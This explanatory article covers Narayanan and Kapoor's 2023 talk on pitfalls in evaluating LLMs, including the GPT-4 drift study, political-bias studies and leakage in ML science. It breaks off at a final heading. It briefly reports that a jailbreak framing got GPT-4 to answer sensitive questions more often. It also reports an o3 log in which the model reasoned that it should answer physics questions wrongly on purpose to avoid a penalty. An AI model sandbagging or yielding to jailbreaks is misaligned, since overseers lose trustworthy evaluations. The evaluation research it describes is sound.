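# Narayanan and Kapoor's "Evaluating LLMs is a minefield" (2023)

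## What the talk argued and the three problems it named

*Evaluating LLMs is a minefield* is a talk by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor about testing large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. An LLM learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Developers don't program each of these abilities separately, so people find out what a model can do mainly by testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that current tests work badly, especially for studying how chatbots affect society, and that there is no quick fix.

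Narayanan and Kapoor gave the talk at the launch of Princeton Language and Intelligence, a university initiative that aims to keep AI expertise in the public sphere. Princeton University's *AI@Princeton* (2023), the event notice, gives the date as 26 September 2023 and announces short talks by more than a dozen faculty members. The slides are dated 4 October.

Most of the material came from the pair's newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. The name goes back to a 2019 slide deck in which Narayanan wrote that much of what companies sell as AI "does not and cannot work", according to VentureBeat's *Princeton University AI Snake Oil professors say generative AI hype has spiraled*. Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer, was Narayanan's doctoral student. Narayanan told Matsakis (2023), in *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’*, that most of the snake oil was in predictive AI, meaning tools that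 are supposed to forecast things like who will do well in a job. Neither he nor Kapoor was hostile to chatbots as such.

### Three cases and three problems

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) begin with a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou that many readers took as proof that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor report that they found changed behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. They then discuss a paper by Motoki and colleagues that reported a liberal bias in ChatGPT, and attribute the result largely to multiple-choice questions and a trick that forced the model to give an opinion. Finally, they discuss GPT-4's passing scores on the American bar and medical licensing exams, and ask whether the model had memorised answers and whether people can learn much about software from such exams at all.

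The three problems in the talk come from these cases. *Prompt sensitivity* means that a model's score changes with the wording or format of the request (the prompt), so a test may measure the prompt rather than the model. If a model gets 95 out of a hundred sums right when they are written as "48 + 67 =", but only 70 when the same sums are written as "Please add 48 and 67", neither score measures only the model's skill at addition.

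*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a test of "honesty" might ask trivia questions and deduct a point for each false answer. A model that knows more trivia would score as more honest, though it may be just as willing to mislead.

*Contamination* means that the test questions, or similar ones, were in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. For example, if a tester copies fifty logic puzzles from a website that includes the solutions, a model trained on that site may solve all fifty, then fail when the tester changes the numbers.

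A tester can check for prompt sensitivity by rewording the request and for contamination by writing new questions. Rerunning a test doesn't resolve problems of construct validity, because the dispute is about what "honesty" or "political bias" should mean when applied to a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor questioned the concept of political bias most strongly, hypothesizing that a chatbot has no such trait apart from its population of users.

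### Capability and behaviour

The GPT-4 case depends on the distinction between *capability*, which is what a model can do under some prompt or set-up, and *behaviour*, which is what it does in response to a given prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor explained this distinction in an earlier newsletter post, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* A model might be able to work through a long calculation and still reply with just "yes" if asked in the wrong way.

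The reason the two can come apart is that developers build a chatbot in stages. *Pre-training* is the long first training on large amounts of text. It takes months for the largest models and costs so much that developers do not repeat it, and what comes out is, in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, "just a fancy autocomplete", which continues a text but does not converse. *Fine-tuning* is the later, cheaper training that shapes how the model responds. It produces the chatting, discourages unwanted output, and happens again and again after release. On this account pre-training supplies the capabilities and fine-tuning brings them out or suppresses them, so one should expect a model's capabilities to stay much the same over time while its behaviour moves around. (The split was cleaner in 2023 than it is now. Developers have since put far more computing power into the later stages of training, and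 some of what models can do comes from there.)

*Elicitation* is the effort, through prompts, tools or training, to make a model show a capability that it has. One success shows that the capability exists, unless the model memorized the answer, but a failure shows only that this particular prompt did not elicit it. The slides give no rule for how many prompts a tester should try before giving up. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that the distinction between lacking a capability and failing to show it is little comfort to users. If an update breaks someone's carefully built prompt, it doesn't help them to hear that the model still has the capability.

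### What the talk leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor limited the talk to questions about the societal impact of chatbots. They set aside the problems of developers who build models or want to choose between them. For those problems, they pointed to HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tasks and scores them on standard measures such as accuracy, robustness and fairness.

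The harms discussed in the slides come from people trusting a model, or a study of a model, more than the evidence allows. The slides do not cover tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, so applying the three problems to tests of catastrophic risk goes beyond what the talk argued.

### Science done with machine learning

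The shorter last part of the talk moves from research on language models to research that uses machine learning, the wider family of methods in which a program learns patterns from data. Here the speakers could draw on their own survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), which collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields. Together, the reviews had found errors in 294 papers. Every review had found *data leakage*, a spurious link between a model's inputs and the outcome, created by how researchers gathered or prepared the data. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is.

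Data leakage can happen in several ways. Researchers may fail to separate training data from test data, for instance by leaving duplicates in both. They may give the model an input that reveals the answer, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Or they may test on the wrong population, for instance on new samples from the same patients when the claim is about new patients.

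Kapoor and Narayanan themselves reexamined research in one field, civil war prediction. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which leaked information about the test data into the training. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in the four papers, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

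Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The proportion of papers with pitfalls varies widely between reviews. One in law found them in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their totals as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. That seems right for the number of faulty papers, but the totals don't give an error rate for science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found something wrong. They also say that a failure of this kind means a claim is poorly supported, not that it is false, and Narayanan admits to several such failures in his own work.

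Contamination is much the same fault in a language model, but it is harder for outsiders to detect. They cannot search the text OpenAI used to train GPT-4 the way a political scientist can open the civil war dataset and find the mistake.

The talk then discusses a dispute that involved both speakers. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) estimated how much of psychology would replicate, meaning that repeating a study would give the same result. Because repeating studies is slow, they trained a model on the text of 388 papers that other researchers had already tried to replicate, then applied it to 14,126 papers from six leading journals. The average paper scored the equivalent of a 42% chance of replicating, and experiments scored lower than other kinds of study. In Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the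 “Replication Crisis”* (2023), Uzzi said the model was about 75% accurate, about as accurate as markets in which experts pool their predictions, and presented it as a tool for scientists and funding agencies.

Crockett, Bai and colleagues (2023) objected to the study in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*, a letter to the journal that had published it. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote the letter and summarised its case in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. The training set was tiny and differed from the papers the model later scored. Wu and colleagues had tried to guard against this difference by training on one subfield and testing on another, but all the training papers had been thought important enough for someone to try to replicate them, which is not true of most papers. Also, if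 funders relied on the scores, authors would learn to write in whatever way raised them.

In a separate letter, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 papers, and three papers with contradictory labels. After they removed the bad entries and retuned the model, its accuracy was 70%, compared with 68% in the original, even though fixing such a clear case of leakage would be expected to lower it. The retuning may account for some of the difference. A more damaging result was that 75 of 220 linguistic features correlated with the model's predictions, though only five did after a correction for the number of comparisons. They concluded that the model was learning partly from how psychologists write, which may differ between subfields for reasons unrelated to sound research.

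Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) answered both letters together in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*. Kapoor and Narayanan, who were not neutral, complained that the reply did not address the substance of their objections.

The slides reduce this to the question of whether LLMs should be used to evaluate grant proposals, and the answer given is "No!", because they attend to style and not to scientific content. That goes further than the evidence, because the model in dispute was not an LLM. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos list its parts as a random forest and a logistic regression, two older methods, working on statistics about words. The worries about gaming and unfamiliar papers would apply to an LLM too, but the finding about style would have to be shown separately for LLMs. Other work gives the general scepticism some support. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*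 describes three other AI systems, whose developers found that none could tell claims that replicated from claims that did not.

### Closed models and licensing

Near the end of the talk, Narayanan and Kapoor add a difficulty that careful test design cannot remove. A *closed* model runs only on its owner's computers, so researchers can use it only as long as the owner allows. They had written about the example of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, which OpenAI said in March 2023 it would withdraw with three days' notice. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, they counted 96 papers with Codex in the abstract, all of which other researchers would soon be unable to check. If someone repeats such a study on a newer model and gets a different answer, they cannot tell whether the original paper was wrong or the change of model caused the difference.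 OpenAI responded by letting researchers apply for access for a limited time. It provided *snapshots*, which are dated, fixed versions, of its newer models, but at that time kept each for only three months.

Their remedy was to use open models, which anyone can download and keep. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Willison (2023) quotes Anna Rogers, who similarly proposed that reviewers should never require a comparison with a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible.

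The talk moves from this preference for openness to policy. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the next month with *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that bad actors would ignore the rule, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls so fast that enforcement would need ever more intrusive surveillance of data centres. They estimated that Falcon, then among the best open models, could be trained for under a million dollars. Licensing would also concentrate the industry in a few firms, and if thousands of products ran on one model, they would all share its security flaws.

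Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that a licence cannot be enforced and that it would shut out competitors are in some tension. Both can hold if the rule binds only law-abiding firms, which is roughly the picture they had in mind. Their treatment of time is weaker. They allow that licensing only the most powerful models might gain a few years, but they treat this as a small benefit. Someone who expects those years to be the dangerous ones would disagree. The argument about licensing is separate from the three problems, and a reader can accept either without the other.

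### The same complaints from elsewhere

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), published the day the slides appeared, covers all three of the talk's problems from an AI developer's perspective. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, changing the answer labels from (A) to (1) or adding a space could shift accuracy by about 5%, and the questions were increasingly likely to be in models' training data. Staff were pleased when some Anthropic models got a perfect score of zero on a test of social bias, but after a colleague questioned the result, they found that the models weren't answering the questions.

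Anthropic's experience also does not fit neatly within the limits Narayanan and Kapoor set for their subject. HELM sends every model its questions in the same form, but Anthropic had trained its Claude models with a particular prompt layout, and without it they sometimes responded oddly. HELM therefore gave a misleading picture of Claude, which shows that prompt sensitivity also affects the framework the talk recommends for comparing models. Anthropic also dealt with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which the slides did not cover. After an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested its models for abilities such as copying themselves, Anthropic's staff realised that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the method. This was a failure of elicitation, and missing a dangerous capability matters much more than getting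 an exam score wrong.

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, returned to the subject the following summer in *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs* (2024). He starts with contamination and with closed models that change or vanish, and mentions reviewing a paper whose authors could no longer repeat their own experiment because the model was gone. He adds a problem that the talk does not name, which is that a model may write excellent text 99% of the time and something unsafe the other 1%. An average score hides those unsafe cases, which are the ones that matter in medicine. Reiter is harsher than Narayanan and Kapoor about the cause of bad evaluations. They do not regard reproducibility failures as a sign of carelessness and think no researcher is immune, whereas he thinks many researchers in the field are simply not very interested in experiments and run them as quickly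 and cheaply as they can.

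## Did GPT-4 get worse between March and June 2023?

By the summer of 2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March, and a widely viewed post alleged that OpenAI had degraded it to save computing costs. OpenAI denied this. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. The study compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on four tasks: solving a maths problem, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles.

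The maths problem made the headlines. Chen and colleagues asked each model whether 500 numbers were prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and themselves, and told it to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, while GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the GPT-4 figures to a wider public. On programming exercises, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%.

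### A test with one right answer

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same model versions on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors besides 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5's default answer had switched the other way, from composite to prime. Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four versions equally bad at the task.

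Narayanan and Kapoor also read the replies. The March version's reply about 19997 listed the primes up to 139 that needed to be tried, then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any of the divisions. They suspected that one round of fine-tuning had happened to include more questions about primes and another more about composites. This is a guess, since OpenAI does not discuss how it trains its models.

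The result on code had a simpler cause. The June version put triple quotation marks around its programs, probably so that a chat window would display them neatly. The marks stopped the programs from running, though a person could have copied out the code without them.

The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not alleging deliberate degradation, and Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. OpenAI had conceded on 20 July that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". Still, a fall from 97.6% to 2.4% makes it easy to conclude that GPT-4 got worse, as most people did.

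### The revised study

Chen and colleagues published a revision in October 2023 that cites the critique. They added 500 composite numbers of their own, marked the code again after removing the extra text, and brought in new tasks. GPT-4's main scores now looked like this:

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites, half each | 84.0% | 51.1% |
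| Counting "happy" numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code, as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The finding on code reversed, with the June version writing more correct programs than the March one. The Wikipedia test had the same flaw, but there it lowered the March version's score. That version sometimes found the right answer but scored almost nothing because it did not use the format that the surrounding software expected. On the medical questions, accuracy fell by about four percentage points while 12.2% of the answers changed, so the update corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

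The primes result held up only in a weaker form. The June version was right about half the time and still called nearly every number composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. It also ignored the request to think step by step, and its replies averaged about four characters, compared with 638 for the March version. When Chen and colleagues left that request out, the March version's score dropped from 84.0% to 59.6%, while the June version's hardly changed. Writing out the steps had therefore raised the March version's score by about 24 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was only pretending to reason.

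### Two sets of composite numbers

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the different composite numbers each side used. The arithmetic that follows is an illustration, not a finding about GPT-4, and neither side published it.

Chen and colleagues drew their composites uniformly from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only those three factors and called everything else prime would get all the primes and 82% of the composites right, scoring about 91% on a balanced set. Narayanan and Kapoor instead multiplied two primes and threw out any product with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. On their numbers, the same model would call everything prime and score 50%.

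An even simpler model could check only the last digit and reject numbers that are even or end in 5. It would score about 84% on the revised set, as the March version of GPT-4 did. The match may be a coincidence, but in the transcripts that Chen and colleagues printed, the model did better on easy checks than on hard ones. It rejected 16450 as even and 9175 as divisible by 5, but wrote that dividing 4323 by 3 leaves a remainder, when the answer is exactly 1441. A model like this could look competent on one set of composites and useless on the other, in which case both sides would have reported their results correctly.

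The happy-number test is better evidence that the March version could reason. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval. The June version answered "one" most of the time and got 35.2% right, so a fixed guess scores about a third. The March version scored 27.0% without the request to think step by step and 83.6% with it. Guessing can't produce a score that high, which is evidence against Kapoor's remark to Scientific American that such models are "just mimicking reasoning".

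The test does not show that the June version had lost the ability, because that version didn't write out its steps and the test could not measure what it would have scored if it had. Finding out would have required a prompt that the June version followed, perhaps one asking for the remainder of every division, which Narayanan and Kapoor said would count as clear evidence of reasoning. On the published evidence, GPT-4 got worse at following certain instructions and better at writing simple programs, but nobody showed that it had lost a skill.

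### Whether capabilities stay fixed

Narayanan and Kapoor were willing to say that GPT-4's capabilities had stayed much the same because they attributed capabilities to pre-training alone. Researchers have since debated this premise as it applies to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training makes successful attempts more likely.

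*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the premise. It compared models on maths problems before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any one of *k* attempts was right, a measure known as pass@k. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds.

In a made-up example, an untrained model has a 1% chance of solving each of a hundred problems on any one attempt. It solves about one problem with one attempt at each, and about 95 with 300 attempts at each. After training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, however many attempts it gets. The training has made the model far more useful without teaching it to solve any problem it couldn't have solved before.

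*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k ignores how a model reached its answer. Bad reasoning sometimes produces the right answer, and this is more likely to happen at least once in hundreds of attempts. When the researchers required both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, training helped at every number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) adds a mechanism, in which a model practises small steps it can already manage and learns to join them into chains of reasoning that were absent before.

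This disagreement is partly about what "capability" means. One success in 300 is usable if the user can check answers automatically, but close to useless otherwise. Either way, it is no longer safe to assume that two versions of a model released a few months apart have the same abilities. That assumption was reasonable for GPT-4 between March and June 2023, but Narayanan and Kapoor started from it rather than inferring it from the data.

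### Drops that a company confirmed

Users who complain that a model has got worse are sometimes right. In July 2023 the programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse. He thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more flaws, and he considered OpenAI's lack of release notes perhaps the bigger story (Willison, 2023). Two years later Anthropic confirmed that the quality of its Claude models had dropped. Its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the investigation and the fixes, and Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that three infrastructure bugs had degraded responses between August and early September. The bugs affected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

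A second episode, in spring 2026, is closer to the GPT-4 case. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes in the product. In March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses had made the program look frozen. Later that month it tried to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had done things. In April Anthropic added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions, which hurt the model's coding in combination with other changes to the prompt.

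None of these changes affected the API, which outside developers use to access the models directly. A benchmark run through the API would have shown no decline, even while people using Claude Code were getting worse results from the same models. Two of the changes reduced either how much the model reasoned or how much of its earlier reasoning it could see, which is similar to what happened when GPT-4 stopped working through the prime-number questions step by step.

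Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The word limit passed several weeks of testing before one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. Chen and colleagues advised companies that build on a language model to keep monitoring it. That still seems right, but they have to monitor it through the product that people use.

### How far wording moves a score

The reversal on the primes was extreme because the model kept giving the same answer to questions that all had the same correct answer. How much scores ordinarily change with the prompt depends a good deal on how the tester marks the replies. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with 12 versions of the instructions for each. One common way to mark a multiple-choice test is to ignore what the model writes and compare the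 probabilities it assigns to the listed options. Under that method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% on a set of science questions, depending on the instructions.

Hua and colleagues then had a second language model judge whether the replies matched the correct answer. Gemma-2 now averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across the 12 versions. They concluded that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid marking rather than the models. The triple quotation marks in GPT-4's code fit that explanation well.

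A steady average can hide changes in individual answers, though. When people marked a sample of the replies, all 12 versions of the instructions led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions, and on only 52% of those in the hardest science set. The verdicts varied more than Hua and colleagues' phrase "minimal impact" suggests.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured this instability directly, also using a language model to mark the answers. They reworded each problem about 20 times and gave the different versions to eight open models of modest size. On average, the share of problems a model solved under at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved under every wording. One model, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of school maths problems as originally written but only 38.2% under every wording.

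These figures sound worse than they are. No single rewording lowered Phi-4's score to 38%. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 21 wordings correctly would get all 21 right only about a third of the time, so a model can have a high, fairly stable average and still have a very low worst-case score. Thakur and colleagues also used a language model to check that each rewording kept the same answer, and did not compare its judgments with people's.

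Stronger models are also sensitive to changes in the prompt, though their scores mostly drop by single digits. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful word-level change, such as typos or odd spacing, lowered Claude's scores by 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's scores by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its scores might drop less in ordinary use, although letting Claude reason step by step reduced its losses only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points on the changes they tried.

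Small shifts matter most when people compare models. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, so a lead of two or three points measured with one prompt is weak grounds for choosing a model.

### Failed tests and dangerous capabilities

Readers took GPT-4's failure on the primes test as a sign that it had lost an ability. In a *risk evaluation*, which tests whether a model could cause or assist serious harm, or is inclined to, the same mistake makes the model seem safer than it is. If a model fails to break into a practice network, its developer may conclude that it can't, even though it would have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool.

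In the revised GPT-4 study, Chen and colleagues asked the model 100 sensitive questions that it was supposed to refuse. The March version answered 21% of them and the June version 5%. When they put each question inside a popular "jailbreak", a story that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, the rates rose to 78% and 31%. The June version was harder to misuse, but testing it with plain questions alone would have understated sixfold how often it could be made to answer.

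Narayanan and Kapoor came to this lesson only after the talk, in a paper with co-authors who include three staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators of *agents*, systems that plan and take actions towards a goal, should read the log of what an agent received, did and produced as well as its score.

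Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with simulated customers, looks up bookings and follows the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 agents, starting with tasks that almost none of them passed. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the official answer contradicted the policy, in eight the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. The benchmark's usual score is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

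The doubling is close to what removing the faulty tasks would produce by itself. If agents had failed all of those tasks, dropping that half of the test would have raised the average to 41.6%. The original evaluations did understate what the agents could do, but a search that starts from failures is less likely to find faults that inflate an agent's score. Kirgis and colleagues call the result under-elicitation, which stretches the term a little, since better prompting would not have fixed a wrong answer key.

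Other cases they collect bear more directly on risk. Adding missing tools often raised agents' scores by more than 10%. Some evaluators counted refusals as failures, which made models that declined a task look unable to do it. Agents attempting cyberattacks kept improving as testers multiplied the limit on how much text the agents could read and write, so a low score may reflect only that limit. Better prompts may not help much with a case like that of OpenAI's o3 model, which reasoned in one log that it should answer physics questions wrongly on purpose because doing too well would bring a penalty.

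For safety work, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to worry most about missing a rare event, since people can check a few false alarms by hand. They also recommend keeping the full instructions in the log and having people check the work of any language model that labels it. Evaluators can see from a log that an agent lacked a tool, refused or ran out of budget, but they have to remove the obstacle and rerun the test to learn what the agent would otherwise have done.

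## Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?

In August 2023 the University of East Anglia announced that ChatGPT had a "significant and systemic left-wing bias". The claim came from *More human than human*, in which Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) gave ChatGPT a political questionnaire, had it answer again as a Democrat and as a Republican, and checked whether its original answers were closer to the Democrat's or the Republican's.

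Motoki and colleagues used the Political Compass, a popular online test with 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, scored here from 0 to 3, with no neutral option. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the researchers ran the questionnaire 100 times, shuffled the statements each time, and averaged the scores. On "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong", ChatGPT averaged 1.42 when answering for itself, 1.43 as an average Democrat and 2.41 as an average Republican.

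Across all 62 statements, the model's own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with those it gave when playing a Democrat and −0.12 with those it gave when playing a Republican. A correlation of 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly, and one near zero means they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.86 when the model played a radical Republican. Its own answers also correlated closely with those it gave as a Labour supporter in Britain (0.98) and a supporter of President Lula in Brazil (0.97).

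A correlation doesn't measure how strong the answers are. If a chatbot's answers were always a tenth as far from the midpoint as a Democrat's, and in the same direction, the correlation would still be 1. That wasn't the problem here, because the model's own answers moved by 0.84 points for every point its answers moved when it impersonated a Democrat.

Motoki and colleagues also ran a placebo test with 62 politically neutral statements, such as whether people would rather eat healthy food than junk food. This time both imitations correlated strongly with the model's own answers, as expected if the earlier gap came from politics. ChatGPT had written the neutral statements, and the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, one was about whether people prefer "a diverse and inclusive community", which is a politically charged topic in the United States.

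### A prompt that left no way to decline

Narayanan and Kapoor responded within days in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* Their first objection was that the study had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, instead of ChatGPT. Motoki and colleagues treated it as a stand-in because it belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, on which OpenAI had based ChatGPT.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection was that the prompt was a *forced choice*, meaning that the model had to pick one of four listed answers, with no option to decline. The prompt also told the model to give no details and to return a row containing the statement, its own choice, and the choices an average Democrat and an average Republican would make. The model always complied. They guessed that OpenAI had trained its models to follow formatting instructions closely, since a request for a fixed format usually comes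 from another program that would break without it.

When Narayanan and Kapoor put the 62 Political Compass statements to ChatGPT as plain questions, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only five directly. GPT-3.5, which powered the free version, declined 33 and answered 24 directly. When given multiple-choice options and told to pick one, both models answered directly about 80% of the time. ChatGPT also declined to place itself on the Political Compass in ordinary chats that Motoki's team had saved.

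The rerun shows that the study greatly overstated how readily ChatGPT gave opinions, but it doesn't rule out a political lean. Narayanan and Kapoor counted an answer as a refusal if it gave only the view of a third party, such as economists, even though such an answer can still favour one side. They also didn't report which way GPT-3.5's 24 direct answers leaned. They concluded that ChatGPT might well express liberal views but that the study was little evidence of it. TechSpot went further, adding "Correction: it doesn't" to the headline of its news story *Study reveals left-wing bias in ChatGPT's responses*.

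How often a model declines to answer can also change between versions. In the study of GPT-4's changes over time, Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions questions from an opinion survey. The March version answered 97.6% of them and the June version only 22.1%. Any score of the June version's politics would have been based on only the fifth or so of the questions that it happened to answer.

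### The order of the parties

Colin Fraser found a more damaging problem when he tried the study's prompt on ChatGPT itself. Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs* quotes his results. ChatGPT agreed with the Democrat more often than with the Republican, but only when the prompt mentioned the Democrat first. When Fraser swapped their order, ChatGPT sided with the Republican. Overall, 81% of the time, it agreed with whichever party the prompt mentioned first.

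A language model's earlier output affects what it writes next. In the study's format, the model wrote its own choice, then immediately the Democrat's, then the Republican's, so it may simply have tended to repeat the answer it had just given.

Shuffling the statements could not guard against this, because the Democrat still came before the Republican in all 100 rounds. Averaging many rounds removes only errors that vary from round to round, so it would not remove one caused by this fixed order. The placebo test couldn't reveal the problem either. Democrats and Republicans have no reason to answer neutral statements differently, so both imitations would match the model's own answers in any order.

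Putting all the statements in one prompt caused another problem. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Fraser found strong evidence that the model stopped following the task partway through and began to answer every statement the same way.

Fraser's result weakens the complaint that Motoki and colleagues tested the wrong model, since their original prompt gave much the same result on ChatGPT. But because he tested ChatGPT, he did not establish how much the order of the parties had affected text-davinci-003. Motoki and colleagues could have found out by reversing the parties in half of their rounds.

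### The model as its own yardstick

Even with a better prompt, the study would have compared the model's answers with the model's own idea of a Democrat and a Republican. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*, Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI pointed out that a model that is bad at imitation could look biased when it isn't. He also noted that some political questions have factual answers, so a model might side with one party because that party is right or wrong more often.

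When Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as a member of the military, its answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican, although the American military leans Republican. They counted this as further evidence of a Democratic bias. It is also evidence that ChatGPT imitates some groups badly, and the study's main result depends on ChatGPT imitating Democrats and Republicans well.

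A better way to measure bias is to compare models' answers with those of real people. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes a study that did this with 60 demographic groups in a national survey. Models trained only on internet text tended towards the views of less educated, lower-income or conservative people, while models refined with human feedback tended towards the views of liberal, better-educated and richer people.

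Motoki's team does not seem to have answered the Princeton critique directly, but its next paper, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), dealt with some of the same problems. The team asked GPT-4 to answer 19 questions as an average American and compared the results with a Pew Research Center survey. They concluded that GPT-4's answers were further left than those of the real average American.

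That conclusion depends on the statistic. When left-wing Americans' answers rose by one point from one question to another, GPT-4's answers rose by 0.75 points and the real average American's by 0.45. The paper emphasises this gap. But the correlation with left-wing Americans' answers, the main measure in 2023, works out at about 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.80 for real Americans, which would put the real public closer to the left. With 19 questions, neither difference is very reliable. The test also measures how accurately GPT-4 predicts the American public's answers, which is not the same as how it answers when it isn't asked to play a part.

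The rest of the paper looks more like normal use. The team had GPT-4 write short essays on 19 political themes from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, and used another language model to compare them. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy, with two ties. This comparison again depended on the model's own portrayal of left and right. ChatGPT also refused to draw three themes from a right-wing perspective, all to do with race or transgender people, but refused none from a left-wing perspective, a simpler observation that avoids this problem.

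### A bias that depends on the users

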